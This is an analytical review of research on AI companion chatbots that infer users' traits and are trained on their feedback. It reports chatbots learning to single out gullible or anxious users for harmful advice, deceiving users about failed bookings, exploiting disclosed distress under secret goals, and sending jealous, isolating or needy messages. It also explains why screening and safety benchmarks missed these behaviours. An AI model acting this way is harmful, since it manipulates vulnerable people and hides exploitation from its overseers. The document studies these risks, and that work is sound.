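Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, asked 566 people to exchange 15 messages with a chatbot built on GPT-4. Participants knew they were talking to an AI but not why. Afterwards, they completed a 60-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (the tendency to experience negative emotions). GPT-4 then estimated each person's scores from the transcripts.

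Accuracy depended on the chatbot's instructions. When it was told to gather information about personality without letting the user notice, its estimates correlated with the questionnaire at 0.443 on average, and at up to 0.640 for individual traits. The average was 0.218 when it was told only to get to know the user, and 0.117 when it acted as a plain assistant.

Participants found the chatbot that was secretly assessing them about as natural, pleasant and engaging as the one that was getting to know them, and they rated both more favourably than the assistant. Companion apps already ask about a user's day, worries and past relationships, so their conversations resemble those with the first two chatbots more than those with the assistant.

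To see what these correlations would mean for targeting, suppose that a system could estimate attachment anxiety as accurately as GPT-4 estimated the Big Five, which Peters and colleagues did not test. If both the true scores and the estimates follow bell curves, the chance that the system puts two randomly chosen users in the right order is

½ + arcsin(r)/π.

For r = 0.443, this is 0.5 + 0.459/3.142, or about 65%, compared with 50% by chance. If the system instead flagged the 100 users out of 1,000 with the highest predicted anxiety, about 29 of them would actually be among the 100 most anxious at the same correlation.

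| Chatbot's behaviour | Average correlation | Pairs in the right order | Correct among 100 flagged users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathers information about personality | 0.443 | 65% | 29 |
| Gets to know the user | 0.218 | 57% | 18 |
| Acts as a plain assistant | 0.117 | 54% | 14 |
| Guesses at random | 0 | 50% | 10 |

This would be far too inaccurate for a diagnosis, but it could be good enough for a product that measures success by message count. Suppose a plea to stay gains messages from the 100 most anxious of 1,000 users and loses some from everyone else. If the system pleads with people at random, the gain from each anxious user must exceed nine times the loss from each other user for total messages to rise. If 29 of every 100 people it pleads with are anxious, the gain need only exceed about two and a half times the loss. Users wrongly identified as anxious still receive the pleas, so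 an audit that looked only at highly anxious people would miss much of the effect.

*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) reports weaker results from a harder test. Three language models estimated people's traits from 555 interviews about recent emotional and social experiences. No correlation between the estimates and the people's own questionnaire scores exceeded 0.25, and the highest was for conscientiousness. For neuroticism, the Big Five trait closest to attachment anxiety, one model's estimates had a slight negative correlation with the questionnaire scores (−0.10).

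Yet the models were highly consistent. In repeated runs, GPT-4o Mini gave the same people nearly the same scores. An auditor should therefore not take a stable profile as evidence of an accurate one, since a system could wrongly treat someone as anxious for months.

Differences in measurement may partly explain the gap between the two studies. Zhu and colleagues used a ten-item questionnaire, with two items for each trait, and random error in such a short test lowers any correlation with it. Their interviewers also followed a script, whereas the GPT-4 chatbot could ask about whatever seemed informative. Correlations were close to zero with 100 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) and rose with 1,000, but the full interviews did no better. A few well-chosen questions may therefore reveal more than years of messages.

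Some models that appear to infer personality from writing rely partly on explicit self-descriptions. Dolan (2025), in *AI's personality-reading powers aren't always what they seem, study finds*, describes research in which models did well partly because writers had mentioned their own personality type. Accuracy fell when the researchers removed those mentions, so the original scores overstated how well the models could infer personality from other cues. An AI companion could still use such self-descriptions, for example when a user writes "I have an anxious attachment style".

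### Attachment style in therapy transcripts

Trained people can recognise attachment style from speech. In the Patient Attachment Coding System, a method for analysing therapy transcripts, a coder labels each of the patient's sentences with one of 59 markers, such as the disclosure of a recent hurtful experience. The coder then combines the markers into scores and classifies the patient as secure, avoidant or preoccupied (high in attachment anxiety). Coding a session takes about 90 minutes, and different coders agree closely.

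Bredgaard, Trinhammer and Bassignana (2025), in *The Language of Attachment*, tried to automate the classification of attachment style using transcripts from 78 patients. They trained RoBERTa, a language model far smaller than those behind current chatbots, on 66 patients and tested it on passages of at least 150 words from the other 12. Five versions of the model averaged 59.55% accuracy. A program that labelled every passage "preoccupied" would have scored 61.80%, because most passages came from preoccupied patients.

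When the five versions voted, accuracy rose to 67.42%. The published percentages imply a test set of 89 passages, of which the vote classified 60 correctly, against 55 for the constant guess. They also make it possible to reconstruct the errors:

| Patient's attachment style | Passages | Labelled correctly | Labelled "preoccupied" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preoccupied | 55 | 53 | 53 |
| Avoidant | 22 | 3 | 19 |
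| Secure | 12 | 4 | 8 |

The vote identified almost all the preoccupied passages because it labeled 80 of the 89 passages preoccupied. A companion that relied on it would offer extra reassurance to nearly everyone, including avoidant people, who tend to find closeness uncomfortable. The passages came from only 12 patients, so even the five-passage improvement over the constant guess could be due to chance.

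Bredgaard and colleagues also tried Llama 3.1 70B, a general-purpose language model, which got 29% right. They call this experiment preliminary, and it used a 2024 model and short passages, so it is weak evidence about what today's models can do with a long history of messages. The success of human coders suggests that patients' words contain the necessary information, at least when a therapist has encouraged them to talk.

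An AI companion trained on user reactions may be able to adapt to users' traits without explicitly classifying anyone. The information it uses about them may exist only in the model's internal activity, which researchers can sometimes interpret. A low score on a test of explicit trait inference therefore does not rule out targeting.

### Does knowing a trait make influence stronger?

In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) warn that a companion's ability to adjust to a user's personality and tastes may increase its influence, but they do not test this. The relevant experiments come mostly from advertising and politics, and their results conflict.

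*Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) describes advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million Facebook users. Ads that matched people's extraversion or openness drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or general ads. *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity* (Eckles, Gordon and Johnson, 2018) objects that Facebook's software helped decide who saw each ad, so the groups may have differed in more than the ad they saw. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports that messages ChatGPT wrote to suit a reader's personality were more persuasive than untailored ones.

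Personal information also helped GPT-4 persuade people in a debating experiment with 900 participants. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, gave the model facts such as its opponent's age, education and political affiliation. The model was more persuasive than human debaters when it had this information, but had no statistically significant advantage over them without it.

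Larger political studies found much less benefit from personalisation. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts showed 8,587 people messages written by GPT-4. Tailoring the messages to a reader's demographic and political profile did not make them significantly more persuasive. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested conversations between nearly 77,000 people and 19 language models. Personalisation added less than one percentage point to the change in people's opinions, and how developers trained and instructed the models mattered far more.

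The larger studies deserve more weight on politics, but they do not show that adapting to a person is useless. A chatbot already adapts to what someone says during a conversation, so a profile may add little. Most of these political experiments also used demographic and political facts rather than psychological traits, and a person's age or party may not predict well which argument will persuade them.

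Errors in the estimate reduce the benefit further. Suppose a tactic's effect rises steadily with a trait and is zero for the average user. If a system uses the tactic only on people it estimates to be above average, it obtains a fraction r of the gain it would get from knowing the trait exactly, where r is the correlation between estimated and true values. GPT-4 reached a correlation of 0.218 by getting to know people, which would yield about a fifth of that gain.

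These experiments measured clicks, purchases or opinions rather than love, usually after one message or a short conversation. An AI companion can try different approaches for months and keep those that bring the user back. In research closer to the subject, on human couples, Dolan (2026) reports in *Are we actually any good at guessing our partner’s attachment style?* that people detect their partners' insecurities fairly accurately, though with some bias, and respond with more affection and comfort. These couples were already together, so the finding does not show that reassurance matched to a person's insecurity can make that person fall in love.

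## How training can single out susceptible users

The main evidence that training can produce targeting is still the simulation by Williams and colleagues, in which a chatbot learned to single out a 2% minority. No published experiment appears to have tested whether this happens with real users.

A system can treat two users differently in three ways. The developer may train a single policy on feedback from all users, and the policy may learn to react to cues in what each person writes. The system may also adapt without further training, because the text it receives changes as the conversation grows or the app adds saved notes about the user. Finally, the developer may separately update a setting for each user, such as how affectionate a character is, or an adapter, which is a small set of extra model weights trained on that user's reactions.

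If the app uses one policy for every user, an outside tester who writes like a susceptible user should get the same replies as a real one. If the app instead updates a model for each user, a new test account will show only how the model behaves before those updates.

### When targeting pays

An invented example shows what a single policy would have to learn. Suppose a companion has 1,000 users, of whom 20 are susceptible. When a user says "I should go to bed", the companion can give an honest reply or a clinging one. Among the susceptible users, 50% give the honest reply a thumbs-up and 90% give the clinging reply a thumbs-up. Among the other users, the figures are 70% for the honest reply and 30% for the clinging one.

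| Who gets the clinging reply | Approvals from 20 susceptible users | Approvals from 980 others | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 686 | 0.696 |
| Everybody | 18 | 294 | 0.312 |
| Only the susceptible users | 18 | 686 | 0.704 |

Targeting susceptible users gives the highest average approval rate, but it earns only eight more approvals per 1,000 replies than being honest with everyone. A company would need about 51,000 ratings in each arm of an A/B test to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

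In practice, the system does not know who is susceptible and has to rely on cues. Let p be the probability that this user is susceptible, given everything in the conversation. The expected approval is then

honest reply: 0.5p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 − 0.2p

clinging reply: 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.6p.

The clinging reply does better only when p is greater than one half.

Before the user has written anything, p is 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio of the cues, which is how many times more often susceptible users show them than other users do. This ratio must exceed 49 for the clinging reply to gain more approvals than it loses. Suppose half of the susceptible users mention a fear of being abandoned, and 1% of the others do. The ratio is then 50, which is only just enough. Out of 1,000 users, about ten susceptible users and ten others would get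 the clinging reply, and the approvals lost among the others would cancel nearly all of the gain. Two independent cues with a ratio of 10 each would work much better, because together they raise p to about 67%.

This threshold is hard to meet. In the earlier calculation based on GPT-4's personality estimates, only 29 of 100 flagged users were among the most anxious tenth. But the threshold is lower when the tactic annoys other users less. If the clinging reply lowered approval among those users by only 4 percentage points, instead of 40, it would raise expected approval whenever p exceeded about 9%, and a likelihood ratio of 5 would be enough. A mild tactic therefore needs much less accurate targeting than a blatant one, and it would also reach more people who are not susceptible.

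### A penalty for changing too much

Developers rarely maximise reward alone. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a common objective, in which training maximises reward while limiting how far the model departs from a fixed policy, usually the original model. In symbols, training maximises the average of

r(s, a) − β log[π(a | s) / π₀(a | s)],

where r is the reward, π₀ is the original policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The policy that does best under this objective is

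π(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) exp[r(s, a)/β].

Suppose the original model clings 1% of the time, and the cues show with certainty that this user is susceptible. Clinging every time would raise expected approval by almost 0.40, but it would add a penalty of β log 100, or about 4.6β. If β is above roughly 0.086, the penalty exceeds the gain, so clinging every time is worse than staying at 1%.

The best policy may still change partway, depending on the penalty strength β. It acts clingy toward this user 97% of the time when β is 0.05, 36% when β is 0.1, and under 3% when β is 0.4, which is close to the model's starting rate. A strong enough penalty can therefore remove nearly all of the benefit of targeting, but it also limits the useful things the model could learn from feedback.

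Being rare gives susceptible users no extra protection, because both the gain and the penalty arise only in their conversations. If the model changed completely for 2% of users and not at all for the rest, the average divergence would be only about 0.09, and a developer who monitored only that average might not be concerned. A penalty also doesn't guarantee good behaviour in practice. Han and colleagues used a penalty when they trained Meta's assistant on heart reactions, and the assistant still learned to say goodbye for no reason.

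### A chatbot trained on simulated thumbs-ups

Williams and colleagues began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful replies. They trained it further with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from replies labelled good or bad. KTO can use the kind of feedback that people leave in an app, unlike methods that compare two replies to the same message.

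In each round, the chatbot held 160 conversations per environment, and another language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on these, used the new version to produce the next round, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

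This procedure helps explain how a small minority of users can influence the model. In a batch of 160 conversations, 2% of users account for about three. Their ratings barely affect the average, but if one of them loves a harmful reply, that conversation can be among the ten best-rated, from which the chatbot learns. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) observes that selecting extremes from a large pool lets even an unlikely harmful strategy enter training.

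The experiments covered four settings, with some 128,000 opening situations written by another language model.

| Setting | The simulated user | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | Discusses a problem such as drinking, gambling or social isolation | Encourage the harmful behaviour |
| Booking-assistance | Wants a ticket or reservation, but the booking tool fails | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
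| Action-advice | Wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time | Leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
| Political-questions | Asks about a political topic in a way that reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

At first, all simulated users gave feedback that rewarded such behaviour. The original model had behaved well in almost all conversations, apart from some about action advice, but within a few rounds of training it began giving harmful replies, which became more extreme. In one therapy-talk conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem considered selling medicine from her workplace to pay for lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her how to avoid being noticed.

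The researchers then made the therapy-talk population more realistic by dividing it into "gameable" users, who rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their harmful habits, and others, who preferred sound advice. The chatbot received a short profile of each user. Gameable users' profiles included a trait suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other profiles described independent people. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while still advising the others appropriately.

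Williams and colleagues also let a model trained with 10% gameable users write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, and only rarely contained openly harmful motives. An inspector could therefore find reasoning that expresses concern for the user in a system that had learned to exploit that user. Such text may not reflect what produces a reply, so it can't show that the model intended to manipulate anyone.

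### Targeting without a label

One objection to the profiles is that a note calling someone gullible almost reveals how that person will react, and no real user comes with such a note. Williams and colleagues therefore ran four more versions of therapy-talk, each with equal numbers of gameable and other users.

One version of the experiment had no profile but kept fairly clear clues in the user's message. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. In a harder version, the two groups' messages were difficult to tell apart. The chatbot struggled to distinguish the groups after a single message but had no trouble after a second turn.

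In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could identify gameable users only from the rest of the conversation. It gave harmful advice in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. This result is probably the most relevant to a companion chatbot, which often knows little about a new user and learns more as they talk. The 20% figure also shows that imperfect targeting harms people outside the targeted group.

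The last version replaced the gullible trait with a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned to target people who liked red faster than it had learned to target people described as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that an explicit warning about gullibility may have made the safety-trained model more careful. This kind of learning can use any cue that predicts feedback, even one with no psychological meaning. In a real product, the cue might be the hour at which someone writes or a habit of apologising.

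These versions largely resolve the objection about labels. But in all four, half the users were gameable, so a cue needed far less predictive power than it would if only 2% were. The researchers note that if opening messages were identical, the results would probably depend on how common gameable users were. They did not report a test that combined weak cues with a very small minority of gameable users, which is the situation a real product would most likely face.

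### Why the obvious remedies did not settle the matter

Continuing to train the chatbot on examples of safe behaviour while it learned from users reduced the harmful behaviour only a little in experiments by Williams and colleagues. They used two public safety datasets, which made up as much as 75% of the training data in some runs.

The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to screen conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried an ordinary instruction to look for harm, a list of principles, a five-point harm scale, and using the rejected conversations as examples of bad behaviour. Screening often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In therapy-talk and political-questions, screening removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline ones that passed.

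Screening changed how the booking-assistance chatbot deceived users. It stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and began discouraging users from booking at all, for example by casting doubt on their plans. The screening model often missed this, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the booking errors and that hiding them was deceptive. A similar filter on a companion chatbot might remove threats and desperate pleas but miss a well-timed remark that the evening will be lonely.

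Using an automated judge to do the rating would not necessarily solve the problem either. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with scoring rules that either emphasised or suppressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points relative to suppressing them. The researchers chose values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values produced changes in both directions.

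Standard safety tests, two for sycophancy and one for toxic language, did not reveal the changes in Williams and colleagues' chatbots. Scores often stayed about the same even for chatbots trained entirely on gameable users, and the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model. The tests' general questions rarely contained the cues that set off the harmful replies. Adding safety data during training improved the scores even in therapy-talk, where it had barely reduced the harm, so a company that relied on those scores could wrongly conclude that it had fixed the problem.

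### Larger models and a different training method

Williams and colleagues repeated the training with three Gemma-2 models from Google, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and again found more problematic behaviour afterwards. The harmful behaviours in the four settings therefore do not depend on a quirk of one Llama model. The 2% demonstration, however, used only Llama.

Eshuijs and colleagues ran the most direct follow-up, training 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three of the settings. Half the simulated users were gameable. Instead of KTO, the team used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares several replies to the same message and reinforces the better ones. This makes rare harmful strategies harder to learn, because the model has to produce one among just five replies to a message.

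Targeting was measured as the gap between how harmful the replies were to gameable users and how harmful they were to others. In therapy-talk, larger models targeted less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between model size and the largest gap reached in training. In the other two settings, larger models targeted more, with correlations of +0.81 for action-advice and +0.72 for political questions.

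The model's role and the way it learned which users were susceptible explain much of the reversal. In therapy-talk, the model played a therapist and received an explicit description of the user's vulnerability. In action-advice, it was a helpful chatbot and had to infer from users' writing style who wanted validation. When the researchers gave the action-advice chatbot a therapist's role, added explicit traits and removed the differences in writing style, the correlation moved close to that in therapy-talk. Larger models seem to have been better at both heeding explicit warnings and exploiting subtle cues.

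A romantic companion may resemble action-advice more closely. Its instructions usually describe a partner instead of a therapist, and users may reveal a need for reassurance through their tone. If the pattern held here, a more capable model would be more likely to target those users. This is an extrapolation from the study's models, which were all several years old and much smaller than today's leading systems.

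Safety training offered some protection. Two models without it became about as exploitative in therapy-talk as the smallest chat models, while safety-trained models of the same size showed little or no exploitation. But the researchers could not identify the vulnerable models in advance. Some models that began with no difference between the two groups developed very different amounts of targeting, and most safety benchmarks did not predict these differences. A sycophancy benchmark was the exception, but it predicted them strongly only in action-advice.

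### Adapting to a user without retraining the model

A chatbot can also exploit what users disclose even if it was never trained on their feedback. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the role of a company's customer assistant in 540 everyday situations. They first recorded which of two options each model recommended, then secretly instructed it to promote the other. In each message, the customer either disclosed a vulnerability, such as feeling too anxious to think straight, or made a matched statement about feeling calm.

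Fourteen of the models followed the secret goal, and 12 used customers' distress or financial strain to pursue it. One assistant, for example, cited a customer's lack of money as a reason to take a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. Across nine models with publicly available weights, the goal increased the share of exploitative replies by 6.7 percentage points more for distressed customers than for calm ones. For customers short of money, the difference was 10.4 points.

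It made no difference whether users said they had nobody to talk to, which was the disclosure most relevant to companionship. Loneliness may have been a poor argument for buying a voucher or an insurance policy, so this result is weak evidence about a chatbot that sells companionship. The targeting also came from an instruction rather than from learning from feedback, so the operator of a companion chatbot could produce something similar by changing a few lines of text.

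Information about a user can affect replies even without a commercial goal. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with messages that invited them to agree with something they should have questioned. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. An earlier conversation involving a different person also raised it, so tailoring replies to the individual does not fully explain the effect. The researchers did not test whether profiles of susceptible people had a larger effect, so the result shows a general risk of personalisation but does not show that models target susceptible users.

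Updating the system for each user could make targeting much easier, because a person's own reactions are better evidence than cues shared with thousands of others. In the invented example, susceptible users are three times as likely as others to approve of a clinging reply, so each thumbs-up triples the odds that the user is susceptible, if the reactions are independent. Four thumbs-ups in a row raise the probability from 2% to about 62%. A susceptible user would give four in a row 66% of the time, and anyone else less than 1% of the time.

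To do this, the system only needs a record of what this person liked, kept either in an adapter or in its memory. The trial replies would irritate most users, so the approach suits a relationship of several months better than a single conversation. Williams and colleagues expect that training a separate adapter for each user would worsen the effects they found, but they did not test this.

### Changing users as well as identifying them

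The calculations so far treat susceptibility as fixed, but a system could also gain approval by making people more susceptible. Suppose, for illustration, that ten clinging replies turned an ordinary user into a susceptible one. An ordinary user approves of clinging replies 30% of the time and honest ones 70% of the time, so those ten replies would earn about four fewer approvals than honest ones. Afterwards, clinging replies would earn approval 90% of the time, 20 percentage points more than honest replies had earned before, and 20 more replies would make up the loss. Training on approval over several months could therefore encourage the first clinging reply, although training only on the reaction to the next reply would discourage it.

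Williams and colleagues cite Everitt and colleagues (2021), who distinguish between exploiting a flaw in the process that produces a reward and changing the process itself, which they call tampering. Williams and colleagues chose the term "feedback gaming" because their chatbots exploited the simulated users' existing preferences without changing them in a deep or lasting way. Making someone fall in love would be closer to tampering, because the person would then value the companion's attention more than before.

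Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, examine when a learning system will act on such an opportunity. They call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve performance, and *hidden* if the learning method would not find that behaviour even with plenty of training. For example, a news recommender could improve its predictions by making its readers' tastes more predictable, but this incentive may remain hidden if its training considers only the next click.

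Their experiments show that changing the training procedure can reveal it. In one test, a program predicted two numbers, and predicting one wrongly made the other easier to predict later. Ordinary training did not teach the program to do this. The researchers then trained several copies of the program in parallel and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. This selection could favour programs that had made worse predictions in one round that made later rounds easier, although each round was scored in the same way as before. In a simulated news recommender, the same procedure made users' interests change earlier, faster and further.

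A company runs a slower loop of this kind when it repeatedly tests new versions of a companion and releases the most successful. Nie and colleagues, for example, judged each version of Meta's characters by a week of engagement, so a version could succeed because of effects that no single reply was trained to produce. But choosing among a few versions is much weaker selection than automated replacement, and no study has shown that it led a companion to change its users' attachment.

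Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by moving each learner between copies of its environment, so that it could not benefit from changes it had made earlier. This worked in their simple tests but not in the simulated recommender. Such swapping would also be awkward to use in a companion, because a companion's appeal depends on staying with the same person.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) estimates, before a recommender's release, how it would change users' preferences, then penalises changes that go beyond what the developer considers safe. In simulations, penalised recommenders kept preference changes significantly closer to the safe ones than unpenalised recommenders did. The researchers had to simulate users because checking the method required knowing people's true preferences, which nobody can observe directly.

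With a companion, it would be difficult to decide which changes are safe, because people's feelings change in any relationship. Krueger and colleagues point out that removing an incentive to change preferences is different from rewarding a system for preserving them. A companion rewarded for preserving a lonely user's preferences might discourage that person from making friends. Williams and colleagues, citing later work by Carroll and colleagues (2024), consider it unclear whether any proposed remedy would be sufficient without unrealistic assumptions.

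### How much carries over to real users

The largest uncertainty in the targeting experiments is how often real people give the kind of feedback the simulated users gave. Language models played the users and followed instructions about what to reward, so the experiments show only what training does with such feedback. Some of the situations were also artificial. In action-advice, simulated users who took the harmful action always had a good experience, which made them rate the chatbot more highly. Eshuijs and colleagues also found low agreement between their simulated ratings and those of a second language model.

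Williams and colleagues respond that their argument requires only a small minority of people to reward harmful replies. That is reasonable, since some users want validation or reassurance more than good advice. But as the invented example shows, this minority must also reward the tactic clearly more than an honest reply, and something they write or do must distinguish them from everyone else.

Data from real people modestly support the idea that such differences exist. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human judgements of chatbot replies. In the collection with the largest difference, people preferred the more validating reply 35.5% of the time and the less validating one 24.9% of the time. In the collection with the smallest, the two figures were almost equal. Much of the preference was for appropriate agreement, which weakens the simple claim that human feedback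 teaches chatbots to flatter. However, the preference for validation was stronger in conversations where the user seemed less open to disagreement. A model could learn from this pattern to agree more with some people than with others, although the pattern concerns opinions and claims rather than affection.

Real feedback is also much sparser than simulated ratings, but a large product can collect enough of it. Meta trained its reward model for hearts on about 100,000 replies that had received one. If 2% of users were susceptible and gave hearts as often as everyone else, they would have given about 2,000 of those hearts. That might be enough for the model to learn a strong pattern but not a weak one. Han and colleagues did not look for such a pattern.

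Reward models trained on real reactions pick up information about the user's state. Nie and colleagues found that theirs gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation and too little to the latest reply. If a developer selects the highest-rated conversations across all users, as in the KTO experiments, this error could teach the chatbot to imitate whatever it had said to people who were already happy. The error makes no difference when the model ranks several drafts for the same user, because every draft gets the same bonus.

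*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes a way to notice such problems. Its model predicts several user behaviours over different periods, rather than one positive reaction, and a developer can reward some of them and penalise others. For a companion chatbot, it could predict whether a user will send another message tonight separately from whether they will return next month. This would not by itself reveal that the chatbot targets susceptible users, because a tactic that causes a minority of users to become attached could improve both measures.

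There is some evidence that training can teach models to mislead real people. Williams and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that training on human judgements taught models to convince evaluators that wrong answers were right. Those evaluators were not users with a relationship to the chatbot. Williams and colleagues did not experiment on real users themselves because repeated deployment would have been expensive and possibly unethical.

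The simulated conversations were also too short to compare closely with the use of a companion chatbot. The main experiments trained on one or two turns. When Williams and colleagues tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and did not produce significantly more harm. Better methods for learning from long conversations might make targeting more effective, but no one has shown this for a chatbot relationship lasting weeks.

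Therapy-talk most resembles companionship because the chatbot discusses personal problems and some users depend on it too much. But the harmful behavior there is endorsing drinking, gambling or theft, which usually goes against the model's safety training. Saying "I missed you" doesn't, and a developer may even have instructed the companion to say it. Training might therefore produce affectionate tactics more easily than it produced harmful advice in these experiments, and a filter for harmful content would be less likely to remove them. But a simulated user can approve of bad advice after one message, while attachment takes time and may not show up in any single reaction.

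## How a chatbot builds closeness and resists a goodbye

Users who fall in love with a chatbot tend to describe a similar sequence. The chatbot answers quickly and attentively, seems to confide in them, remembers what they have told it and treats them as special. Later it may say it needs them, turn the conversation romantic or sexual, and discourage them from leaving. Few relationships include every step, and the order varies. Researchers have run experiments on mutual disclosure and on goodbyes, but most of the evidence about the steps in between comes from users' accounts.

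Chen and Hiniker collected the most detailed accounts for two papers released in September 2026. Both papers concern the same 16 people, so they are not independent evidence. Each person gave an interview of about an hour. Twelve then had a week to choose screenshots from their chat histories in response to 13 prompts, which asked for moments such as a bedtime conversation or a tense one. Another participant shared a complete log. The researchers call this a diary study, although participants mostly looked back at old conversations.

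The screenshots preserve the chatbots' exact words, which people might otherwise misremember. But participants chose what to share, and the researchers recruited some of them because they had already posted about their relationships online, so the excerpts may not be typical.

### Quick, attentive replies

A companion system answers within seconds at any hour, usually expresses sympathy, and often ends with a question. Psychologists call the sense that a partner understands, values and supports us *perceived partner responsiveness*, and consider it central to intimacy. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study had busy friends in other cities, and said her chatbot's instant replies spared her the anxiety of waiting for an answer. Another said her Replika companion followed everything she wrote with a further question.

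Users also noticed when this attention was missing. One woman, angry with her companion, told it she was going to bed. It answered "Goodnight", which would suit most people, but she became more upset.

The best evidence for this step concerns loneliness. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp cite their earlier finding that AI companions reduce loneliness because users feel heard. Feeling heard may also help someone fall in love, but that research did not test this.

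### Mutual self-disclosure

People often grow closer by taking turns revealing things about themselves. In 1997 the psychologist Arthur Aron and colleagues published a procedure that produces this effect between strangers. Pairs spend 45 minutes answering 36 increasingly personal questions. In the original experiments, these pairs felt closer afterwards than pairs who had made small talk. Each answer invites a similar one in return, and a sympathetic response makes the next disclosure less risky.

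In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) adapted this "Fast Friends Procedure" for text and ran two randomised studies with 492 participants. Each conversation lasted 15 minutes, according to the preprint. The AI partners had invented biographies, including one of a 25-year-old called Anna. According to The Debrief's *AI Outperformed Humans at Emotional Connections*, some participants made small talk while others discussed treasured memories and personal values. The researchers told some participants that their partner was human and others that it was an AI.

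When participants believed they were talking to a person, the AI's answers made them feel closer than real people's answers did, though only in the deeper conversations. The AI had no such advantage when the researchers labelled it as an AI. The result shows that a language model can write disclosures that bring strangers closer, even though it has no memories or family to disclose. It does not show that a chatbot would beat a human rival for a companion user's affection, because these users generally know they are talking to software.

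*10 Questions to Fall in Love with ChatGPT* (2025) found less effect from the label. A language model wrote all the answers in that experiment, and whether participants thought a human or an AI had written them made no significant difference to closeness or romantic interest. Both depended instead on how good and how humanlike the answers seemed. The two results are compatible because only Kleinert and colleagues compared AI answers with human ones. An AI label could stop a chatbot from creating more closeness than a person would, yet still leave users feeling close to it.

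A companion chatbot can tailor what it says about itself to the user. An autistic man told his Kindroid companion that his family did not understand him, and it replied that its own family seemed to hate its autism. He said this helped them relate to each other. Users may also confide more in a chatbot because they don't expect it to gossip. One man recalled that a girlfriend's friends had spread his secrets, and he felt that a distant company would have no interest in them.

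### Remembered details

When a companion chatbot mentions something the user said weeks ago, the user may conclude that it cares, as one woman did when hers brought up small details from old conversations. A Replika user said that the more the app learned about her, the more endearing she found it.

These accounts conflict with the trial by Kirk and colleagues, which found no effect of chat memory. People in a long relationship with a chatbot may value memory more than participants in a month-long trial do, or they may be wrong about what drew them in. Memory may also matter most when it fails. For example, one man had told his ChatGPT companion almost everything, but he stopped confiding in it about his mother because he would have had to explain the background again.

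### Signs of exclusive affection

Some companions told users they were uniquely important. A character on Character.AI called one woman the most important person in its life and more or less proposed to her. When a Replika user worried about dying alone, her companion reassured her that she would meet people and added, "you have me". She said this changed how she saw it, from a tool to something more like a person.

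Being chosen can make a relationship feel secure and worth protecting. It may also make other people seem less necessary, especially if the chatbot presents itself as the only one who understands. When one woman's parents did not support her going to a concert, her chatbot suggested that they might not see how much it meant to her and promised to stay by her side even if others did not understand her.

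A companion chatbot can also send jealous messages. After one woman mentioned her human boyfriend, her companion asked why she had another man, and later sent notifications asking why she was with someone else. She started calling her boyfriend her "best friend" in the chat, which made the companion's replies a little more positive.

However, affectionate chatbots did not always encourage isolation. The Replika companion also told its user that it might be good for her to go out and talk to people. A ChatGPT user said his companion encouraged him to move beyond a controlling former relationship. Nobody has measured how the balance between isolating and supportive messages affects attachment.

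### Claims of need

A companion can also present itself as the one who needs care. When a ChatGPT user wrote that he was tired of studying, his companion said it was worried that once his life improved "you'll stop talking to me altogether". He immediately asked what was wrong. A woman's companion questioned every morning whether she really loved it, and did not accept her answer when she swore that she did.

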